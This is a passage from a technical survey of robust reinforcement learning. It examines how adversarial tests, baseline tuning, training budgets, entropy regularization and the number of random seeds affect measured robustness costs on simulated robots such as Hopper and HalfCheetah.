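| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 1,566 |
| Hopper | 2,390 | 1,575 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 3,791 |
| Ant | 3,164 | −637 |

Nakanishi and colleagues trained their own policies and used the median among their training runs, so the differences within each row reflect both the strength of the search and chance variation in training. If the policies had been identical, the lower number in each row would be the better estimate of the worst case. On Walker2d, a wider set of tests produced a higher score, which shows that training variation matters. On Ant, both factors seem to matter. The PA-AD adversary trained with PPO lowered the score to 896, well below the 2022 figure, and the one trained with SAC lowered it to −637.

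Stronger tests also change which base learner seems to need robust training. On Hopper, plain SAC earned 3,199 in the nominal environment and 2,979 in its worst test, a loss of 7%, while plain PPO fell from 3,018 to 871. On HalfCheetah, with a radius of 0.15, the picture is different:

| Policy | Nominal | Uniform random noise | Lowest of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 | −128 |
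| PPO with the 2020 penalty | 5,613 | 5,510 | 2,839 |
| SAC | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 |
| SAC with the 2020 penalty | 6,350 | 6,127 | 2,026 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 | 5,900 | 4,647 |

The same penalty lowers nominal return by 304 points with PPO and by 4,635 with SAC. All three robust policies have a nominal return of roughly 6,000, so the difference comes from the standard policies. SAC learned a gait that earns almost twice as much as PPO's, but that gait appears fragile, since even random noise cuts its return by 42%. PPO never learned this gait, so its robust version had less return to lose. This suggests that using PPO as the base learner hides part of the intrinsic cost on HalfCheetah, although the evidence is weak because it rests on one median policy per method.

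Both robust versions of SAC give up more than 4,600 points of nominal return and also score lower than SAC under random noise, so testing with random noise alone would show no benefit from them. In the worst of the full set of tests, VALT-EPS gains 4,698 points over SAC, giving up 1.06 nominal points for each point gained.

VALT-EPS scored lowest on HalfCheetah, 4,647, against an attack that picks each error using the policy's own estimate of its future return. It scored above 5,200 against all four learned adversaries, even though the attack is simpler than they are. Learned adversaries are usually stronger, but a study that relied on them alone would have overstated this policy's worst-case score by more than 500 points.

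### Overfitting to one adversary

A learned adversary can be weak because the agent has adapted to its pattern of attack, like the robot that trained on pushes from the left and learned to lean that way. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that training against a single adversary can cause this.

One study tested whether agents were robust to adversaries they had not trained with by swapping adversaries between training runs. Each agent trained with its own adversary using PPO, and the adversary added its action to the agent's, as in the noisy version of Tessler and colleagues' method. The adversary could add at most a quarter of the agent's maximum action. Each agent then faced adversaries that had trained with other agents under different random seeds. Agents scored high against their own adversary and very low against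 the others. All the adversaries obeyed the same limit, so an agent's score against its own adversary was far above its worst case under that limit. The test takes almost no extra compute, because a study with several seeds has already trained the other adversaries.

Their remedy is to train each agent against a small population of adversaries, one of which is drawn at random for each episode. Agents trained against three adversaries kept most of their score under swaps. Two features of the comparison favor them. Each score in the three-adversary case is an average over the three adversaries from one seed, where a worst-case test would take the lowest of them. Each adversary also gets only about a third of the experience, so it may be weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues concede that weaker adversaries could explain the result and point to a separate test on altered mass and friction, averaged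 over ten seeds:

| Task and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction grid | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, held-out friction changes | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction grid | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out friction changes | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, mass and friction grid | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
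| Ant, held-out friction changes | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against a population of adversaries helps a lot on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. On the grid, training against a single adversary did slightly worse than training without one for two of the three robots. This contrasts with the original RARL results, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL's hand-picked points of attack explain the difference. The researchers also used the grid to select training settings, so the held-out rows are cleaner evidence. None of these scores is a nominal return. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the grid multiplied friction by 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves out the nominal value of 1, so the table doesn't measure how much nominal return training against a population loses.

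Liang and colleagues saw similar behavior in a PA-ATLA policy for Walker2d, which had learned to hop on one leg. They interpreted this as possible overfitting to one adversary. The WocaR policy instead kept its body low.

### How much harsher the worst case is than noise

An adversary that knows the policy, sees the true state and plans its errors over a whole episode is an unusual thing to meet. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, separate the ingredients for action perturbations. They add a bounded error to each motor command and choose it in four ways:

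- Random: any size up to the limit, in a random direction.
- Biggest: always the maximum size, in a random direction.
- Min-Q: the error that most lowers the estimated return, on the assumption that nothing goes wrong afterwards.
- Min-OA-Q: the same, on the assumption that the worst errors continue.

| Walker2d policy | Nominal | Random | Biggest | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
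| TD3 trained with random noise | 3,830 | 3,790 | 3,819 | 3,189 | 1,064 |
| Tessler and colleagues' method | 2,616 | 2,571 | 2,467 | 2,389 | 1,070 |
| OA-TD3 | 4,725 | 4,713 | 4,637 | 4,006 | 1,172 |

Plain TD3 loses under 1% to random errors and 9% to random errors of maximum size. It loses 51% when the errors are chosen to target its weak points, and 81% when they are also chosen to account for later errors. Most of the damage therefore comes from targeting and planning, which are absent from friction, worn gears and noisy sensors. A study that reported only the last column would make TD3 look useless for a robot that will only meet conditions like those in the second or third column.

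Such a study would also make a large loss of nominal return look like a reasonable trade for protection. In Nie and colleagues' results, Tessler and colleagues' method loses 1,337 points of nominal return and gains 330 in the hardest test. It does worse than plain TD3 under both kinds of random error. Nie and colleagues took the better of its two versions in each column, so the trade-off for a single policy could be worse. Training with plain random noise gained 324 points in the hardest test and lost only 123 points of nominal return. Nie and colleagues' own method, OA-TD3, has a higher nominal return than TD3, so plain TD3 had not found the best nominal policy here.

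If researchers tune a method on a test, the strength of that test can change how much nominal return the method gives up. OA-TD3 has a weight that shifts training toward nominal return or toward the worst case. Favoring nominal return worked better under random errors, and favoring the worst case worked better under Min-OA-Q. Researchers who tuned on random errors would choose a policy that gives up less nominal return but is more fragile under the hardest test.

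How much weight the worst case deserves depends on the use. In the 2025 HalfCheetah results, SAC beats VALT-EPS by 511 points under random noise and loses to it by 4,698 in the worst test. If every episode has one condition or the other, VALT-EPS has the higher expected return once the worst case makes up more than about 10% of episodes. The worst case could be that common for a system that people have reason to tamper with, but this is hard to imagine for a robot arm behind a factory fence. Testing the arm against the strongest adversary can still be informative, because a policy that survives it will also survive any milder error of the same kind and size.

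### Lower bounds on the worst case

A search approaches the worst-case return from above, and no number of failed attempts proves that a worse perturbation doesn't exist. A certificate approaches it from below, with a value L that the policy's return can't fall under for any perturbation within the radius. Combining the two gives a guarantee about protection,

$$W(\pi_{\text{rob}}) - W(\pi_{\text{std}}) \ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{rob}}) - J(\pi_{\text{std}}, \nu),$$

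because the certificate can only understate the robust policy's worst case and a search can only overstate the standard policy's. Suppose someone certified a return of 2,000 for the WocaR policy on Walker2d (an invented figure). Plain PPO scored 804 under PA-AD, so the protection would be at least 1,196 points and the cost at most 0.26 per point, whatever adversaries researchers invent later. If the certificate were below 804, it would guarantee no protection at all.

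Known bounds are usually too loose for this. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an adversary can lower a policy's discounted return by at most αD. Here D is the largest difference, in total variation distance, that an allowed error makes to the policy's action probabilities, and

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max},$$

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, while no two discounted returns can differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore empty unless D is below about 0.01. For a policy that draws a single torque from a bell curve, this means that no allowed error may shift the average torque by more than about 2.5% of the curve's standard deviation. When a policy acts without randomness, as trained policies usually do in tests, D equals 1 as soon as the action changes at all. The theorem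 still justified the penalty on changes in action, but it can't put a useful number on a trained robot.

WocaR's estimate of the worst case comes closer to a usable lower bound. For each observation, WocaR computes a range containing every action that an allowed error could provoke, then estimates the return if the agent took the worst action in that range at every step. Because the range is wider than necessary, the exact value under this assumption is below the true worst-case value. However, WocaR approximates that value with a neural network and looks for the worst action with a numerical search, and either step can make the estimate too high. Liang and colleagues show that the estimate rises and falls with the measured worst-case return during training, but the two are on different scales, so the estimate can't be used as a certified return and its looseness can't be measured.

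For games with a few discrete actions, other methods certify single decisions by proving that no allowed error changes the chosen action in a given state. The agent's return equals the nominal return if this holds in every state it visits, but a failure in one state may lead it to states that nobody checked. RADIAL, which trains policies with bounds of this type, earned 1,178 points in the Atari game BankHeist without errors and 1,176 under a common test that picks errors step by step. Under PA-AD at the same radius of 3/255, it earned 508.

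## Baselines: tuning, training budget and simple alternatives

Training shortfall in either policy changes the measured gain in protection as well as the measured cost. Let s₀ be the return that the standard policy misses in the nominal environment because of poor training or tuning, and s₁ the return it misses under a perturbation. Let r₀ and r₁ be the same two losses for the robust policy. If C is the cost and G the gain in protection between two well-trained policies, a study measures

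$$\hat C = C - s_0 + r_0, \qquad \hat G = G + s_1 - r_1.$$

A weak standard policy hides the cost and usually enlarges the gain. A weak robust policy inflates the cost and shrinks the gain. The returns in this example are invented:

| Training | Nominal, standard | Nominal, robust | Perturbed, standard | Perturbed, robust | Measured cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
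| Standard policy weak | 4,400 | 4,500 | 1,200 | 3,000 | −100 | 1,800 |
| Robust policy weak | 5,000 | 3,900 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 1,100 | 900 |
| Both weak | 4,400 | 3,900 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 500 | 1,200 |

When the standard policy is weak, robustness appears to involve no loss of nominal return. When the robust policy is weak, each point of protection appears to reduce nominal return by 1.2 points instead of 0.33. When both are weak, the two errors happen to cancel in the measured loss of nominal return but not in the measured gain in protection.

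A weak baseline always lowers the measured cost of robustness, but it can raise or lower the measured gain, because better training can reduce the standard agent's return under perturbation (s₁ < 0). When Mankowitz and colleagues tripled the standard agent's training, its return on the perturbed tests stayed flat or fell. If better training raised the weak standard policy above from 4,400 to 5,000 in the nominal environment and lowered it from 1,200 to 900 under perturbation, the measured cost would rise from −100 to 500 and the measured gain from 1,800 to 2,100, so the weak baseline would have understated both.

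### Unequal training budgets

ATLA, which alternately trains an agent and an observation adversary, usually gets more training than its baseline. Its official release trains plain PPO for 976 rounds of 2,048 steps and ATLA for 2,441 rounds, or about 2 million steps against 5 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets in their library to reproduce the conditions of the original results. Their training curves show that PPO still made meaningful progress in its second million steps, so it may not have finished learning when training stopped. If so, part of ATLA's advantage comes from extra experience, and the cost of its robustness looks smaller than it is. Training PPO for 5 million steps would show the size of this effect.

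The stronger variant, ATLA-SA, also has a recurrent network with a memory of the last 100 steps, while plain PPO uses only the current observation. Memory can help an agent detect a constant sensor error, whether or not it trained with an adversary. The matching baseline would be PPO with the same memory, trained for the same 5 million steps.

Comparing agents after equal numbers of training steps isn't always fair either. Chen and colleagues gave SAC 1 million steps and PPO 2 million because PPO learns less from each step. On Walker2d, with the same type of GPU, the PPO run took 0.8 hours on average and the SAC run 1.6 hours. Matching steps would therefore favor SAC, while matching hours would favor PPO. The problem mostly disappears when the robust and standard agents share a base learner and a budget. In Chen and colleagues' simulated humanoid experiment, all five methods built on PPO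 and trained on about 147 million interactions.

Comparisons of methods that learn from recorded data can have the same imbalance. In the same library's locomotion tasks, the robust methods RORL and RAMBO received 3 million and 2 million learning updates, as in their own releases, while the standard methods received 1 million.

### Default settings

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration of how much results depend on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and network size. The researchers changed one setting at a time in widely used algorithms and averaged five runs of 2 million steps each. With two layers of 64 units in its policy network, PPO's average return was 2,790 on Hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah. With layers of 400 and 300 units, it was 61 and −1,180. The larger network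 raised DDPG's return on HalfCheetah from 4,198 to 5,579, so no single network suited both algorithms. Henderson and colleagues note that each PPO update changed the policy about 34 times as much with the large network, which suggests that the other settings needed adjusting too.

If a study ran a robust method with the small network and plain PPO with the large one, it would report that robust training raises nominal return on Hopper by 2,729 points, even if the adversary had no effect. Few researchers would make such an obvious mistake, but a learning rate that suits one method slightly better is much harder for a reader to notice.

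A baseline's score also depends on which codebase it comes from. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO, the base learner in the original RARL experiments, from three codebases with the same network, and its returns on HalfCheetah were 1,939, 834 and 205. A robust method run from its inventors' repository and a baseline run from another could therefore differ by more than a thousand points for reasons unrelated to robustness.

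The choice of base learner also affects the comparison, because a baseline that is strong on one task can be weak on another. In the same experiments, DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah and TRPO averaged 1,255, but on Hopper TRPO averaged 2,965 and DDPG 1,632.

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied 11 settings for PPO, 7 for SAC and 8 for DQN across simple control tasks, small grid worlds and simulated robots, with five seeds for each value. The worst value of a setting came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases, and median performance dropped by less than 20% in only 13. One or two settings usually dominated, but which ones depended on the task. For PPO, the learning rate dominated on one task and the limit on policy updates on another.

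A single configuration for all tasks is a risky baseline. Chen and colleagues used the same PPO settings on three locomotion tasks, a maze and a reaching task, and changed the network only for a car-racing game with image input. The robust methods used their native training procedures. If those procedures came with settings tuned to the same locomotion tasks, the comparison hides some of the cost of robustness. Henderson and Eimer studied ordinary training, so their evidence shows that this effect could be large, but not how large it is in a robust comparison.

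Tuning the baseline properly takes less computation than it may seem. Eimer and colleagues found that performance mostly changed smoothly with each setting and that settings rarely interacted. They also compared automated searches with an algorithm that its developers had tuned by hand for the Procgen video games, using 810 training runs. One search method, DEHB, tries many configurations briefly and continues only with the promising ones. With the computing time of 16 full runs, it already ranked slightly ahead of the hand-tuned version (average rank 1.7 against 2.0), and with 64 runs the lead was the same size (1.0 against 1.3).

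### More tuning for one side

Robust methods tend to get more tuning because they have more settings. Suppose researchers try three values for each of two settings of a standard agent and each of four settings of a robust one, which adds, for example, the adversary's strength and learning rate. They would test 9 standard configurations and 81 robust ones. If the configurations differed only by luck, and their scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 points, the best of 9 would score about 450 points above the average and the best of 81 about 730. If the study picked each method's configuration with the highest nominal return, the extra attempts would make the robust method look about 280 points better and hide that much of its cost.

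Evaluating on new seeds removes this kind of luck. Eimer and colleagues tuned agents on one or three seeds, then ran the best configuration on ten new seeds. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better. In Acrobot the agent swings up a two-part arm, and in Pendulum it swings up a single rod. Random search tries configurations at random, while PB2 trains several agents at once and adjusts their settings during training.

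| Agent, task and search | One seed: when tuned | One seed: on new seeds | Three seeds: when tuned | Three seeds: on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Acrobot, DEHB | 71 | 341 | 76 | 381 |
| PPO, Acrobot, random search | 78 | 137 | 88 | 99 |
| SAC, Pendulum, PB2 | 78 | 841 | 133 | 171 |
| SAC, Pendulum, random search | 89 | 168 | 151 | 159 |

Tuning on three seeds closed most of the gap between scores on the tuning seeds and scores on new seeds, except for DEHB on Acrobot. Tuning on more than three seeds generally made results on new seeds worse. If a paper reported its own method's score on the tuning seeds but the baseline's score on new seeds, the same PPO agent on Acrobot could score 71 as the method and 341 as the baseline.

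Eimer and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give the new method and the baselines the same tuning budget, and to tune on one set of seeds and report results on another. Researchers can do this without much trouble. For example, *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of environments that change over time, used 200 tuning trials per run and kept the tuning seeds separate from the evaluation seeds.

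### Tuning on the test perturbations

Robustness studies can also leak test information through tuning. Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning on the training setting, never on the test setting. Studies of robust methods often break this rule because the most important hyperparameter, the strength of the adversary, is hard to choose without a perturbed test. Tessler and colleagues chose α from returns at changed masses, and Vinitsky and colleagues selected hyperparameters on their grid of masses and frictions. If the standard agent was tuned only for nominal return, it did not have the same chance to adapt to the test.

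Tuning on nominal return can also fail to identify which standard agent is robust. In one experiment, described in the next part of this section, several agents did well without disturbances, but only the one trained with the largest bonus for randomness withstood strong disturbances.

A fair study needs two standard agents. One should be tuned for nominal return, because the cost of robustness is defined relative to the best standard policy in the nominal environment. The other should be tuned on the same perturbed validation tests as the robust method, to measure how much that method improves performance under perturbation. Final scores should come from perturbations that were not used in tuning.

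Choosing the best policy of a training run raises the same issue. Chen and colleagues scored the final policy of each run, except for RFQI, a robust method that learns from recorded data, which kept its own rule of reporting the best checkpoint. They argue that scoring its final policy would break the method. If only the robust method may report its best checkpoint, choosing that checkpoint by nominal return hides some of the cost of robustness. Choosing it by return under perturbation raises the measured gain in robustness and may also raise the measured cost.

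### Why SAC is already somewhat robust

A robust method has to beat both a well-tuned standard agent and simple alternatives that need no adversary. One such alternative is SAC, which many studies already use as their standard agent. SAC gives the agent a bonus for random actions, equal to a coefficient times the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the actions are.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show why this entropy bonus protects against changes in the reward. Suppose an adversary must add at least ln(1/p) to the reward of an action that the policy takes with probability p, and always adds the minimum. A policy that takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time gets an extra 0.11 for the common action and 2.30 for the rare one, an average of 0.33. A policy that splits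 its choices evenly between the two gets 0.69. These averages are the entropies of the two policies, so an agent that maximizes reward plus entropy is maximizing its reward against an adversary that adds less when behavior is more predictable.

This form of robustness requires giving up some reward. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) uses an example with two actions worth 2 and 1. With an entropy coefficient of 1, the optimal policy takes the better action 73% of the time and earns 1.73 on average, 0.27 less than if it always took that action. With a coefficient of 0.2, it takes the better action 99.3% of the time and loses less than 0.01, but its entropy is about 14 times smaller. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the amount of change in the dynamics that their guarantee allows grows at least in proportion to the policy's entropy, so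 the agent with the smaller coefficient may gain little protection. If a study tests SAC by always taking its most likely action instead of sampling from its policy, the loss disappears, but some of the protection could too.

The guarantee for changed dynamics has a condition that matters in practice. It applies when the agent trains on a pessimistic version of the reward, which is roughly

$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r$$

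for an episode of T steps, if the dynamics are equally random in every state. An agent that trains on an ordinary reward r̄ is therefore protected with respect to a different reward, exp(T r̄). In an episode of 1,000 steps, two outcomes whose ordinary rewards differ by just 0.01 differ by a factor of about 22,000 on that scale. The theorem helps explain why SAC shows some robustness, but it doesn't promise that Walker keeps its ordinary return when its torso gets heavier.

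Derman and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that SAC's entropy bonus covers only uncertain rewards. For uncertain dynamics, the exact robust objective needs a second penalty, α γ‖v‖‖π‖, which SAC lacks. Here α is the size of the uncertainty, γ the discount factor, v the vector of state values and π the action probabilities in the current state. Their conclusion is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's result, which is only a lower bound, for a particular set of dynamics and with the altered reward.

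*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that for any set of possible rewards, there is a reward function for which entropy-regularized learning produces the robust policy. But that function is the logarithm of the robust policy itself, so writing it down requires solving the robust problem first.

The penalty of Derman and colleagues could still provide robustness with little computation. On a 5-by-5 grid, evaluating a fixed policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with ordinary robust optimization, and both gave the same value. The experiment did not measure returns under perturbation. The method's convergence guarantee also requires a small uncertainty set, with a radius α of at most about 0.002 for 25 states and γ = 0.99.

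### What the experiments with SAC found

Eysenbach and Levine tested entropy-regularized agents in several ways, and the results support a moderate version of the claim.

One study used Tessler and colleagues' benchmark, in which the robot's mass differs between training and test, to compare SAC agents with a small and a large entropy coefficient against plain DDPG and both versions of Tessler and colleagues' robust method. Over five seeds with 30 episodes each, the agent with the large coefficient was at least competitive with the robust methods. Those methods were built on DDPG, so the result could also reflect SAC being a better base learner. That hardly matters to a practitioner who wants a robust policy, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether adversaries help, because a robust method that beats only DDPG hasn't been shown to beat SAC.

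In another test, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers moved the puck sideways after 20 steps. All agents did well when the puck was not moved, but only the agent with the largest coefficient withstood large shifts. In an insertion task, the researchers searched for the worst position of the hole. SAC and standard training both almost always succeeded when the hole moved slightly. Only SAC solved the task at shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimeters, and neither did at larger shifts.

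The proposed explanation is that SAC learns many ways to do a task. When a new obstacle blocked the usual route, a policy from standard training kept hitting it, while some of SAC's routes went around it. With plain noise added, the standard policy also got past an obstacle in a navigation task, but it strayed into areas with a high penalty. SAC varied its randomness by location and stayed predictable near those areas.

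These results concern rewards and dynamics and don't carry over to errors in the agent's observations. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, such errors wiped out SAC's return on HalfCheetah. Eysenbach and Levine also say that entropy bonuses aren't necessarily the ideal approach, since someone still has to choose the coefficient, and that SAC may not be robust for the uncertainty sets that other work uses.

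### A small comparison on cartpole

*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), an early independent study from the Vector Institute, compares PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP, all trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. RAP, from Vinitsky and colleagues, trains against several adversaries. Without disturbances, all four methods performed very similarly, so the measured cost of robustness was close to zero. Because the task is easy, this is weak evidence about the cost on harder ones.

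Glossop then disturbed the forces on the pole, the motor command or the observations with random noise, a sudden lasting change, a brief pulse or a repeating wave. PPO most often had the highest score, and it withstood a lasting error of up to 5 newtons in the motor command, much more than the other three agents. RARL scored highest when random noise affected the motor command, but RARL and RAP showed no significant advantage over the standard agents when noise affected the forces on the pole.

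Training with random noise mostly did not help. PPO and RAP generally did best when trained without noise, even in noisy tests, and adding noise to the observations during training brought the return close to zero. Extending PPO's training from 1 million steps to 2 million made its results worse. Glossop suggests that the network may have been too small to learn both the cart and the noise.

The comparison has weaknesses. It covers a single task and doesn't vary physical parameters such as mass, the kind of change under which Pinto and colleagues reported RARL's gains. The score also divides by the number of steps in the episode, so a policy that drops the pole quickly can score higher than one that balances it poorly for all 250 steps. Glossop notes that this sometimes inflated SAC's score. Still, the comparison shows that an algorithm's name doesn't determine its rank, since the "robust"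 methods did not beat PPO on most of the disturbances.

### Measuring a robust method against the best simple alternative

Other results also favor simple methods. Domain randomization beat M2TD3 on Tanabe and colleagues' narrow-range tasks. In Nie and colleagues' Walker2d tests, plain random noise protected TD3 about as well as Tessler and colleagues' method, at a much smaller cost. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SAC with domain randomization performed best among the online methods on changed dynamics and on delayed execution.

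Robust methods have also outperformed standard ones in some fair comparisons. The robust agent of Mankowitz and colleagues still beat a standard agent that had been given three times as much training. M2TD3 had better worst-case return than domain randomization in most tasks, and VALT-EPS withstood observation attacks that severely degraded SAC's performance. In the tests of Chen and colleagues, ATLA-SA performed best under observation and action perturbations, although it used the extra steps and memory described above.

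Whether a robust method is worth its cost depends on how much it improves on the best simple alternative. Ayabe and colleagues tuned robots either on random motor faults, a form of domain randomization, or adversarially, on the worst faults a search could find. The table, calculated from their scores, shows what adversarial tuning adds over random tuning.

| Robot | Extra nominal score given up | Extra score under adversarial faults | Cost per extra point |
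|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 18.2 | 26.1 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.11 |
| Ant | 4.2 | 35.4 | 0.12 |

Each extra point costs almost twice as much on Hopper as it did in the comparison with an unprotected policy. On HalfCheetah, where random faults already provided nearly all of the protection, it costs about seven times as much. With five runs per policy, a difference of about 4 points on HalfCheetah could be noise. On Ant, the adversary added protection beyond what random faults provided, at little extra cost.

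## Random seeds, noisy minima and the choice of which policy to report

Two training runs with identical settings can produce very different policies. The random seed sets the network's initial weights and also affects the experience the agent collects, because an agent that tries different actions sees different data. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare these two sources of variation to nature and nurture. Each run therefore has its own training shortfall, so the measured cost of robustness depends partly on which seeds the study used.

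### Ten runs of the same algorithm

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the test covered the whole training curve and neighboring points on a curve are correlated. Still, a study that labeled one group "standard" and the other "robust" would have reported a cost or gain from robust training when the groups differed only in their seeds.

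*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found the same for DDPG as well as TRPO and concluded that researchers could make a baseline look significantly worse by varying only its seeds. It also noted that several well-known codebases contain a function that searches for the best seed.

The amount of noise depends on the algorithm and the task. Over five runs, Henderson and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 3,664 to 6,574 for DDPG's return on HalfCheetah and 2,854 to 3,076 for TRPO's return on Hopper. They then multiplied each set of scores by 1.25 and simulated how often a study would find the increase significant. The increase was always significant for TRPO on Hopper and never for DDPG on HalfCheetah. If robust training lowered return by a similar amount, the drop could also go unnoticed on HalfCheetah.

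### What a study with five seeds can detect

*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) proposed choosing the number of runs with a power analysis. The power of a study is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size if that difference exists. To detect a difference Δ between two methods whose returns vary across seeds with standard deviation σ, each method needs about

$$n = 2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

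seeds. The two z values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power, so n is roughly 15.7 (σ/Δ)².

Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 20% of return and robust training lowers return by 10%. Detecting that drop takes about 63 seeds per method. The table shows what studies with fewer seeds can detect at the same standard deviation.

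| Seeds per method | Smallest cost found with 80% power | Chance of detecting a true cost of 10% | Chance that the robust method looks better than the standard one despite that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 35% | 12% | 21% |
| 10 | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| 20 | 18% | 35% | 6% |
| 63 | 10% | 80% | 0.3% |

These figures are slightly optimistic for small studies because the normal approximation treats σ as known. With an ordinary t-test, the smallest cost detectable with five seeds is about 40%, not 35%.

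A study with few seeds can hide the cost of robustness if it treats "no significant difference" as "no cost". With five seeds, a measured difference of zero still has a 95% interval of about ±25% of return, which is compatible with a substantial cost. Reporting averages without intervals can also make noise look like a cost. If two methods are equally good and each is run with five seeds, 21% of studies will show a cost above 10%, and another 21% will show a gain above 10%.

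Reporting only statistically significant costs can also exaggerate the cost of robustness. With five seeds, a measured cost has to reach about 25% to be significant. So if the true cost is 10%, every study that reports a significant cost overstates it by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

The 20% standard deviation is an assumption, and the required number of seeds is proportional to its square. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning applied to trained language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across seeds. By the same formula, detecting a gain of 5 points would take 16 seeds, 3 points would take 44 and 2 points would take 99. Pinto and colleagues used 50 runs per method, which was unusually many for robust reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 20%, even 50 runs would reliably detect only costs of about 11% or more.

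The benefit of extra seeds also depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, ran 20 seeds on eight tasks. Averaged over tasks, the width of the confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to rank the methods. With ten seeds, the width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. *CRAX* describes the benefit of more than five seeds as small on most tasks. That is reasonable for comparing methods that differ a lot, but an interval 22% wide is usually too coarse to measure a robustness cost of 10%.

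Rare failures are harder to deal with than ordinary variation between runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, ended very badly. At that rate, a study with ten runs has about a 60% chance of including no failures, and a study with five runs has a 77% chance. A study that misses them reports an average that is too high and a spread that is too small. If robust training fails on 5% of seeds, most five-run studies will therefore miss that part of its cost, and the rest will overstate it, because one failure in five runs is a rate of 20%.

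### Intervals and averages over several tasks

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed how much published rankings depend on luck. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to simulate separate studies. Papers on this benchmark mostly used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. The uncertainty in that median became small only with 50 to 100 runs. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on.

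Since few groups can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend two tools that make better use of a handful. One is the stratified bootstrap, a way of calculating intervals by resampling:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as the study has, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the summary score from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

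The other tool is the interquartile mean, which pools the normalized scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. One extreme run can't dominate it, and its confidence intervals are much narrower than the median's.

A confidence interval for the cost of robustness should describe the difference between the two methods. Readers often check whether the methods' separate intervals overlap, but this can miss real differences. If both averages have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are 3.9 standard errors apart, while a direct test of the difference needs 2.8. Patterson and colleagues recommend paired tests where possible. These tests compare the two methods seed by seed, so that an unlucky starting position affects both.

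The interquartile mean can hide the cost of robustness. In an invented example, eight standard runs all score 4,600, while six robust runs score 4,500 and two collapse to 900. The robust runs' mean is 1,000 lower than the standard runs' mean, but their interquartile mean is only 100 lower because it excludes both collapsed runs. Patterson and colleagues object to using the interquartile mean for a single task, because failed runs reveal a real weakness of the algorithm. They consider it most useful across many tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones would distort the average.

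In the example, 100 is the relevant cost for a user who can train several policies and discard the failures, and 1,000 is the expected cost for a user who trains only once. The 100 is also the better estimate of the intrinsic cost, because the collapses are training shortfall. A study that reports only the interquartile mean leaves out how often training fails.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that a bootstrap can make small studies reliable. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks, which gave them nearly exact true scores. They then simulated studies with 10 to 1,000 seeds and counted how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true values. They advise against relying on these intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task, and found that identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of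 seeds.

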